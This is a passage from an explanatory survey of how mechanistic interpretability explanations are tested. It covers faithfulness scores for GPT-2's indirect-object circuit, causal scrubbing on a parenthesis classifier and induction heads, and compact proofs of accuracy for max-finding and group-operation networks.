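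Miller and colleagues calculated the GPT-2 circuit's faithfulness percentage separately for each prompt. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

An extreme score can result from dividing by a small number. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, even though both only mildly favour the right name. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such scores are an artifact of this division and don't indicate a major defect in a circuit. Small divisors probably don't explain the spread in the middle half of the scores, because the model's logit difference on this task is usually well above zero.

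The order of the arithmetic also matters when denominators are small. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score for the same circuit.

### The choice of ablation

Most of Miller and colleagues' paper is about a more basic problem, which is that the score depends on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. The score tended to fall when they replaced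 activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence. Averaging over more prompts raised it.

There is often no correct choice of ablation, because each one removes different information. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that make the model predict a name at all. Replacing the output with its average over similar prompts keeps that signal, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

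They showed the same thing in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, because removing it destroys information the program needs. It doesn't belong if its value is instead replaced with the value from another input, because the replacement contains the same positions. So even when the program is known exactly, which connections make up the circuit depends on the ablation method.

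Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of GPT-2's mistakes discussed earlier, also found that faithfulness depends on the replacement values. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 with averages as replacements and 0.644 with values from other prompts. (Their formula first subtracts the score of an empty circuit, so 0.956 isn't directly comparable with 87%.) Using values from other prompts also lowered the circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers from 99.5% to 91.2%, but raised its agreement with the model's mistakes from 15.2% to 40.6%.

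### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. They applied three strict ones to six published circuits, and the indirect-object circuit failed all three tests.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen on about half the prompts, and the team allowed a margin of 10 percentage points. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically related to the full model's. The scores were related, so some information relevant to the task lies outside the 26 heads. The minimality test removes a connection from the circuit and compares the effect with that of removing one from a random path added to the circuit, which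 is presumably useless. Some of the circuit's connections mattered no more than the random ones, and the team could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests, so the tests aren't impossibly strict. Oddly, though, the equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, but the imaginary circuit with logit differences of 7.0 and −0.8 would pass because it beats the model exactly half the time.

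Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests against random circuits and found the indirect-object circuit significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Strangely, when the replacement values came from altered prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so the team warned against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

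### Searching for the worst prompts

A hardware engineer would want to see which inputs make the circuit fail. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) comes closest to showing this. It compares the circuit's predictions with the model's on a million pairs of prompts, each made up of a normal prompt and another that supplies the replacement activations. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the model were certain of a name, a divergence of 7 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

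When both prompts in a pair had the same place and object, as in the original dataset, the average divergence was 0.59 and 99% of pairs were below 2.49. The worst was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. The prompts on which the circuit fails look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" and gives it nearly 700 times the probability of its second choice.

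The two researchers then mixed the prompts freely, so that the replacements could come from a sentence with a different place and object. The average divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. Under the proposed mechanism, this mixing should be harmless, because none of the 26 heads needs information about the place or the object. Causal scrubbing, a more general test, relies on the same reasoning. A circuit for a different task, completing a range of years, did much better, with a worst divergence of 0.60 on matched pairs.

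Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculated that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but a basketball also appeared in several of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues later found direct evidence that the object matters. They searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

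The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit did not. The team replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the corresponding information for "snack". On 107 of the 137 prompts, this change alone restored the correct name. The simple procedure of crossing out the repeated name does not account for the object's effect on the answer.

### From explanation to benchmark

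Few researchers now treat the 26 heads as a complete explanation, but the task and the circuit are still in heavy use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made indirect object identification one of four tasks in a benchmark for methods that find circuits automatically. To deal with the ablation problem, they fixed the replacement prompt for every test prompt. They also split faithfulness in two. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the model's connections. The two scores are

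CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

which the benchmark approximates from ten circuit sizes. A circuit that outperforms the model, with f = 1.5, improves the first score but worsens the second. The first therefore suits a search for components that help with the task, and the second suits an attempt to explain everything the model does, including what its negative heads do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on this benchmark, in which combining several methods worked particularly well.

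The original criteria are also still in use, though with different meanings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits Wang and colleagues for its four measures of a circuit, but it defines "minimality" as the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit contains, so a circuit can score well and still include useless parts.

Others have added error bars. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of tests needed to be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ:

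n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives about 18,400 tests. With 100 tests, the margin is nearly 14 points. The formula assumes that the researcher chooses n in advance, so Asiaee also provides wider intervals that remain valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good.

Researchers have begun to build AI agents that do interpretability work, and rediscovering a known circuit is an obvious test for them. But this circuit is so well known that an agent may just remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the circuit from memory, including the correct labels of two induction heads. GPT-5 wrongly credited the work to Anthropic; it came from Redwood Research and Berkeley.

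### Comparison with an equivalence check

All these scores come from samples, but this task has few enough inputs to check every one. One recent version uses 12 templates and 149 names. If a template fixes everything except the names, there are 12 × 149 × 148 = 264,624 possible prompts, fewer than the million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran. Using averages as replacements, a researcher could test the circuit on every prompt. The test would probably find many disagreements, so the main obstacle to a universal claim about this circuit is that the claim would be false.

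The role of specification is also split between the full model's output and the procedure of crossing out the repeated name. The faithfulness score tests the ablated model against the full model's output and doesn't use the procedure. If someone swapped the descriptions of what the name movers and the induction heads do, the circuit would still score 87%. The evidence for those roles comes from separate experiments on individual heads. If the procedure were compared directly with GPT-2, the two would disagree on the 0.7% of prompts where the model gives the subject a higher probability than the indirect object.

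A failed hardware check can return a counterexample, which gives engineers a specific input to investigate. A score of 87% doesn't identify such an input, and a failed hypothesis test yields only a verdict and a measure of confidence. The adversarial search is more useful here because it returns prompts. Zhang and colleagues worked much as a hardware engineer would, starting from particular failures and tracing them to missing parts. But a search over samples can't prove that no worse prompt exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* aims to provide that kind of guarantee for continuous ranges of inputs around chosen examples.

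### What a partial account can predict

Defenders of these scores can reply that the scores don't need to certify anything to be useful. A score helps a researcher decide which heads to study next, and an incomplete account may still predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model.

Wang and colleagues tried this themselves. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. In their prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and John then gives somebody a bottle of milk. They added a sentence in between saying that Mary has a good day. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase. This is a modest success for the explanation. Wang and colleagues admitted that they didn't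 fully understand what the heads do on these prompts, and that people could have found such prompts without the circuit.

When Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 recovered mistakes, they found that the omitted heads act mostly through heads already in the published circuit. They reproduced 120 of the mistakes just by feeding the altered output of the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in the original circuit. The published circuit therefore includes the correct pathway but omits some of its inputs.

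The roles are also useful for testing new theories. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines how a model responds as an intervention grows stronger. It intervenes on two of the name movers at seven strengths, with 300 prompt pairs each. The published circuit had already assigned the roles, so nobody could choose the heads to suit the theory.

The most careful test of a prediction is in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026). They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and so have opposite answers, and copied the outputs of selected heads at the last word from one prompt to the other. In GPT-2 small, copying the outputs of three heads switched the answer on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs, and no single head or pair of heads among the 144 could do so. In five other models with the same architecture but different random starting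 points, two heads were enough. This claim is narrower than the original one because it identifies heads that carry the answer at the end but doesn't explain how they get it.

He and colleagues also measured how often small samples lead to false claims. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set of heads, so any claim to exceed it was false. Testing every candidate set on 100 prompts produced such a claim 38% of the time, because one of the many candidates often exceeded the threshold by chance. With 2,000 prompts, this happened 16% of the time. Their own procedure keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%, and it made no false claims in 3,600 trials. Applied to seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000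 interventions for each. The guarantee is statistical and covers the success rate on prompts drawn from the same templates, so a circuit confirmed at a 90% threshold can still fail on nearly one prompt in ten.

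## A parenthesis checker: causal scrubbing and what it can miss

The faithfulness score for GPT-2's name circuit shows whether 26 heads are enough to do the task, but doesn't test what each head is supposed to be doing. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests both together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes its goal as an interpretability equivalent of property-based testing, in which a programmer writes a rule that a program should always obey and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it.

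Any explanation of a model implies that many details shouldn't matter, and causal scrubbing tests those implications. If a head only detects whether a name has appeared before, we should be able to replace its output on one sentence with a repeated name with its output on any other such sentence without hurting performance. The method makes all such replacements at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

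### Two graphs and a correspondence

The researcher first represents the model as a graph, G, in which each node is a computation and each edge carries one node's output to another. The explanation is a second graph, I, whose nodes compute things that people understand. A correspondence, c, matches every node of I to its own node in G, and every edge of I must have a matching edge in G. Anything in G without a match should be irrelevant to the behavior.

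In the team's small example, the model takes three numbers. According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Node C also feeds into D, but if the explanation is right, C and the third number don't affect the output.

One run of the test starts from a reference input, say (5, 1, 7), for which the correct answer is "true". The algorithm then works backwards from the output and draws a random input from the dataset for each node:

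| Node | What the drawn input must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer "true", like the reference | (2, 9, 0) |
| A | A first number of 3 or less, like D's input | (1, 8, 4) |
| B | A second number above 3, like D's input | (6, 4, 2) |
| C | No requirement | (0, 3, 8) |

In the last step, A keeps the 1, since only the first number should matter to it, and gets its other two numbers from another random input, so it might run on (1, 5, 6). B keeps the 4 and might run on (3, 4, 9). D then combines these activations of A and B with C's activation on (0, 3, 8). If the explanation is right, A's check fails, B's succeeds and the model still answers "true". The reference input contributes only its label, and its three numbers never enter the model.

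Suppose instead that B really checks the third number. In this run B would receive a 9 and the answer would be right by luck, but in other runs the third number would be random and the model would often be wrong. Loss measures how little probability the model gives the correct answer. The test averages the loss over many runs, so a wrong explanation usually raises the average.

Redwood calls this kind of replacement resampling ablation, because the new value is always one that the component produced on some input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, argue that replacing values with zeros or averages can mislead. They imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 instead if M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so M2 looks useless. Resampling gives M2 a normal-looking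 value from a different input, so the model doesn't switch to M3, and its performance drops.

### The parenthesis classifier

The first real test was on a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. "(())" is balanced, while "())(" isn't, although it has two of each parenthesis. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

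The team had already studied this model by other means and believed that it makes two checks. The string must contain equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. And reading from right to left, the model must never have seen more opening than closing ones. The team divided its explanation into three claims (head 2.1 is head 1 in layer 2, counting both from zero):

1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with "(", and head 2.1 makes the right-to-left check.
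2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has stored the proportion of parentheses that are opening ones.
3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and each position carries the result of the right-to-left check up to that point.

| Tested | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
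| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The percentage recovered places each loss on a scale between the original model and a baseline in which the researchers shuffle the correct answers among the strings. For all three claims it is

(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.72

This scale is generous. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

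−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57

which counts as 87% recovered. The model scrubbed according to all three claims has a loss more than twice as high. It does have better accuracy, 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so its trouble is that it is very confident when it is wrong. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and they warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

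More specific claims score lower because they permit more replacements. The full explanation lets the test combine up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. That head outputs "unbalanced" if any position looks bad, so a small mistake in the explanation about what a position carries has about 40 opportunities to make the answer wrong. The errors also compound. Claim 2 alone raises the loss by 0.23 and claim 3 alone by 0.38, but together they raise it by 0.92, more than the sum of 0.61.

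A claim can also score fairly well despite a mistake. An earlier version of claim 1, which said that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only the counts, scored 88%. Adding the check for an opening "(" raised the score to 93%, but there was no sign in the 88% that a check was missing.

When Chan and colleagues made an early version of claim 3 more specific, by splitting the signal at each position into parts and resampling them separately, the score rose from 77% to 84% when it shouldn't have. Mixing parts from different strings had diluted the misleading evidence that a single string would have supplied. They decided that the improvement wasn't legitimate, since the more specific explanation also permits the original replacements, which score 77%.

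### Induction heads

The second test used a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Some of its heads do induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" again.

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies. In the simple account of induction, queries and values come straight from the tokens, and keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. When tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the performance, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%, but all three tested together recovered only 35%.

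The team then revised the explanation step by step:

| Revision | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leave the previous-token head and three others unscrubbed | 91% |
| Scrub them again, but treat the three others as if they always looked at the current token | 86% |
| Allow for the previous-token head's odd behavior around quotation marks and a few common tokens | 89% |

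The team preferred the version that scored 86% over the one that scored 91% because the 86% version makes a more definite claim about the first-layer heads. So the highest-scoring explanation isn't necessarily the best, and a researcher can always raise the score by claiming less.

These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for parentheses. Here 0% is the loss after replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text. That replacement raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentage is the share of this 0.053 increase that the explanation recovers. The team used the score to guide its revisions of the explanation, so the final figures aren't an independent test.

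### False explanations that pass

A false explanation that gets a perfect score is easy to build. For example, we can reverse the final answer in the correct explanation of the model with three numbers, so that D is supposed to answer "false" whenever either number exceeds 3. The reversed explanation is wrong for every input, but it still sorts the inputs into the same two groups, so it permits the same replacements and gets the same score. Causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to decide which inputs are interchangeable and never compares the model's answer with the explanation's. A hardware equivalence check would compare the two answers and immediately return a counterexample.

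An explanation can also pass because it contains no claims, which is the counterpart of a vacuous pass in hardware. If every node of I holds the whole input, two inputs are interchangeable only when they are identical, so the test replaces nothing and the model recovers 100%.

The dataset also limits what the test can detect. If the first number is always 1 or 8, "greater than 3" and "even" divide the inputs the same way, and no replacement can reveal which property the model uses. A vague label causes a similar problem. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that a node labeled "sorts the list" covers both quicksort and mergesort. An explanation that broke quicksort into steps could fail on a model that uses mergesort.

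Chan and colleagues give an example in which the explanation omits an inhibiting component. An induction head adds 10 to a logit, an inhibiting head subtracts 3 and the rest of the model adds 3. The total is 10, so the induction head seems to account for the whole logit. The team expected such exact cancellation to be rare, but GPT-2's name circuit contains heads that lower the right answer's logit.

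Errors can cancel across inputs as well. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls*, the correct answer is the sum of several digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. The model adds them all up but then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false explanation is that the model ignores the final number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

| Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
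|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, which gives a score of 100%. Checking each run separately would expose the problem, because half of the errors change. A model with no errors couldn't pass this way. Errors can't be negative, so if the average stayed at zero, no replacement can have caused an error.

In hardware equivalence checking, cut points also produce combinations of signals that can't really occur, but these cause only false alarms, because the checker requires agreement on every combination. Causal scrubbing instead averages the loss, which the extra combinations can lower as well as raise.

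The replacements can even supply information the model can't compute. Chan and colleagues describe a game in which a model guesses one bit of a scrambled number. A correct guess scores 2 in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong guess scores −1 or −20, and "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't unscramble the number should guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25 if both kinds are equally common. If someone claims that this model gives the correct answer in hard rounds, the test will replace a hard round, half the time, with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct answer. The average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the model's real score.

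### Open to refutation

Chan and colleagues wrote that causal scrubbing can't be used like Lean or Coq, programs that check mathematical proofs. They regard explanations as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn an explanation that looked good. They also suspect that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, so no efficient method could always do it. NP-hardness alone wouldn't rule out a practical checker, since the SAT problems behind hardware checks are also NP-hard in general, and solvers still handle many of them.

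To fix this, they propose letting an adversary add details to an explanation. Each detail rules out some replacements, and if the score then changes a lot, the original explanation left out something important. They didn't know how to handle an adversary who redraws the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original explanation.

Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls* discussed choosing the worst replacements instead of random ones. In the example with the final number, always substituting 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and expose the false explanation.

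### Interchange interventions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more complicated one. Its basic requirement is that a change inside the network and the matching change in the explanation have matching effects.

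An interchange intervention could run the earlier model with three numbers on (1, 2, 7), for which the answer is "false", but replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4). In the explanation, A's check now succeeds and the answer becomes "true", so the model's answer should also change to "true". Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, because A's check gives different results on the two inputs. It tests only whether the replacements it permits preserve performance, while an interchange intervention tests whether a replacement has the predicted effect.

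Interchange interventions reject the explanation with the reversed answer because it disagrees with the model even before any intervention. They can also reject the one in which every node holds the whole input. Suppose that in this explanation D copies its input from A. If we run the model on (5, 1, 7) but replace A's activation with its value on (1, 9, 0), the explanation has (1, 9, 0) at D and answers "true", because 9 is greater than 3. In the real model, A's check now fails and B's input is still 1, so the answer is "false".

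Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, so a single component can send different values to the components that read it. An ordinary interchange intervention gives each component one value per run, so causal scrubbing can reject an explanation because of a mixture of inputs that interchange interventions never produce. The disadvantage is the computation it requires, since the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

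### Shlegeris's verdict

A few months after publication, one of the authors commented under the post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the percentages. They would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct if it had scored 95%, but of the scores they actually got, they wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

Buck Shlegeris, another comment on the page shows, eventually became more pessimistic.

 

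He still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but thought its main contribution was negative. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that interpretability research never would. The results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability within months, and he wished the team had never started. He would rather judge research on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

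Shlegeris also suggested that few people had adopted the method because it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations are in fact bad. Some readers had objected that causal scrubbing sets the bar too high. He replied under *Practical Pitfalls* that he doesn't see how a model that really has the claimed structure could fail the test, but he was unsure how much a middling score should count against an explanation.

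Another researcher replied to his retrospective with cases in which the method had worked. This researcher had used it to check explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic, and those explanations held up quite well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. All of these examples involve toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris. By the 2026 survey's estimate, circuits in general typically explain only 60–80% of the variance in a behavior.

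### Recent uses

Parts of the method seem to have spread further than the full algorithm. Makou and colleagues used resampling to test whether their 75 circuits could do a task alone, but didn't use the recursive procedure. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the principle behind causal scrubbing to transformers trained on data from a random process that the experimenters specified, so they can compare a proposed explanation of the model's internal states with that process.

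The practical tests that Shlegeris favors have had some success on a task similar to parenthesis checking. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied a model of Python code that has to close either a flat list or a nested one. They concluded that it measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, much as head 0.0 calculates a proportion. They checked the circuit with mean ablation and manual activation patching. If their explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The team hadn't known about this failure before the explanation predicted it, and the full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

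*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that looks for the worst case. The method splits a model's weights into small components and estimates which ones matter for each input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so the method tries random ones and also uses gradient ascent, which adjusts a combination step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. This is a much harder test than averaging over random replacements, but it is still not a proof.

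## Finding the largest number: explanations turned into proofs of accuracy

Causal scrubbing gave the full parenthesis explanation a score of 72%, but its inventors weren't sure what that meant. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that is easier to interpret, in which the explanation is used to prove that the model is accurate. Anyone can prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove nearly as much with far less computation. The length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore show how good the understanding is.

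### The models

Each model reads K numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiment K is 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team could run the models on all of these, but could not have done so with longer sequences. The models are one-layer transformers with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,000 parameters. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, using fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

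According to the explanation, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 17, 42, 5 and 40, the head gives 42 nearly 12 times as much attention as 40 and gives 17 and 5 almost none, so 42 gets the highest logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

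The head might also respond to the order of the numbers, and the last number can influence the output directly, without passing through the head. Both effects are small. When the team removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

### From an explanation to a bound

Gross and colleagues used the explanation to design programs that take a model's weights and return a number b. They proved that, for each program, b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running a program on a particular model then completes the proof that the model's accuracy is at least b. Nearly all of the proof consists of the program's calculations, so the team measured its length in arithmetic operations.

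If a model doesn't work as the explanation claims, the program still returns a valid bound, but a low one, possibly zero. Wrong guesses in SAT sweeping likewise don't make the result incorrect.

The programs also assume that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would do the most damage, which the team calls pessimal ablation. This is stricter than ordinary ablation, and errors can't cancel out in an average as they can in causal scrubbing.

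### Three proofs

In the table, v is the number of possible values (64) and d is the length of the model's internal vectors (32). The bounds are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations when K = 4 | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^(K+1) · K · d | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³K² | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | v²K² + v²d | about 2 million | 70.2% |

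Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy without using an explanation, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the computation by more than 64.

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number. If the largest and last numbers are fixed, a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than repetitions of the most harmful one. So the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For [17, 42, 5, 40], these include [17, 42, 17, 40] and [5, 42, 5, 40]. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original.

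There are roughly v³ combinations of three numbers, however long the sequence is. For each combination, the program assumes the least favorable order, which lowers the bound only slightly because order hardly affects these models. The bound is nearly five points below the true accuracy because the program counts a sequence as correct only if the model passes all the related checks, and the model gets some sequences right without passing them all.

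A program can't go below v³ if it examines every combination of three numbers, so the subcubic proof uses more of the explanation. Attention depends on a number's size and very little on the last number in the sequence, so the program can group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful of them. If the next-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as a failure. It bounds the last number's direct influence separately, by taking the worst case over all 64 values.

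Taking the worst case of each term separately can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose one term in a calculation is 10 when y is small and 0 when y is large. A second term is within 1 of 0 when y is small and within 1 of 10 when y is large. Their sum is never below 9, but a program that minimizes each term separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses a large y for the first term and a small y for the second. Moving the second term's average for each y into the first term fixes this. The first term is then always 10, the second is at least −1, and the bound is 9. This method raised the average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation. It helps only if one variable accounts for most of the variation, and the explanation shows where that is true.

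The team tried 102 strategies: running every input, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the subcubic proof. Some variants have bounds around 30%, and a few have bounds of almost zero.

Overall, the proofs that use more of the explanation have worse bounds, which seems odd for a method meant to reward understanding. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs are shorter, so they compress the model more, and compression usually loses information. The fair comparison is between proofs of similar length, where better understanding does help. One group of proofs assumes that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Models that fit this pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds, though closeness of fit explained at most about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

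The cubic proof's advantage grows with K. On further models trained on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Running every sequence of 20 numbers through the model would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

These guarantees are weaker than a successful equivalence check. The program proves the model correct on a large share of the inputs and leaves the rest undecided, without producing a counterexample. The specification it checks is "output the largest number", so the proof doesn't directly establish that the model uses the claimed mechanism. The theorems also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. The team expects existing methods to handle the rounding but left that for later work.

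### Structureless noise

The explanation of a model always leaves out many small effects with no apparent pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise.

Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer ahead of its nearest rival by 5, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is typically about 1. A total of −5 or lower would occur about once in 3.5 million cases. But a proof has to allow for all 100 terms being negative, which gives

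5 − 100 × 0.1 = −5

and guarantees nothing, even though the model is almost certainly right.

The model calculates attention scores by multiplying several matrices together. A program that carries out the multiplication can measure the unexplained remainder, which is small. A program that saves computation by approximating each matrix separately must allow for the errors combining in the worst way. Its estimate of the remainder was orders of magnitude too large, so the accuracy bound was worthless. In deeper networks, errors from one layer can also grow in the next.

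Cut points cause similar false alarms in hardware checks, but an engineer can then add a rule about how the cut wires are related. For structureless noise, there may be no such rule. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't add up.

### Rival explanations of group networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a disagreement. They studied networks with a single hidden layer that receive two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. The 120 possible reorderings, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a group.

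Two earlier teams had explained these networks differently. One argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but it didn't explain how the neurons multiply them. The other described a process of elimination. For example, a neuron might respond only when the combined reordering does not move object 2 to position 4, and then favor all the answers consistent with that. This is called the coset explanation because the sets of reorderings involved are known in mathematics as cosets.

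Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and reordering the objects permutes the vectors in the same way. Different neurons handle different pairs of vectors. If all 25 pairs are present and correctly weighted, a symmetry of the network makes all inputs equivalent, so one run is enough to check all 14,400.

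A real network follows the explanation only approximately, so the program builds an idealized network that follows it exactly and calculates how far ahead the right answer is. It then calculates how much the differences between the two networks could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

The team trained 100 networks, and running every input confirmed that they were essentially perfect. The program based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The program based on the new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Its bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others, so the average is misleading.

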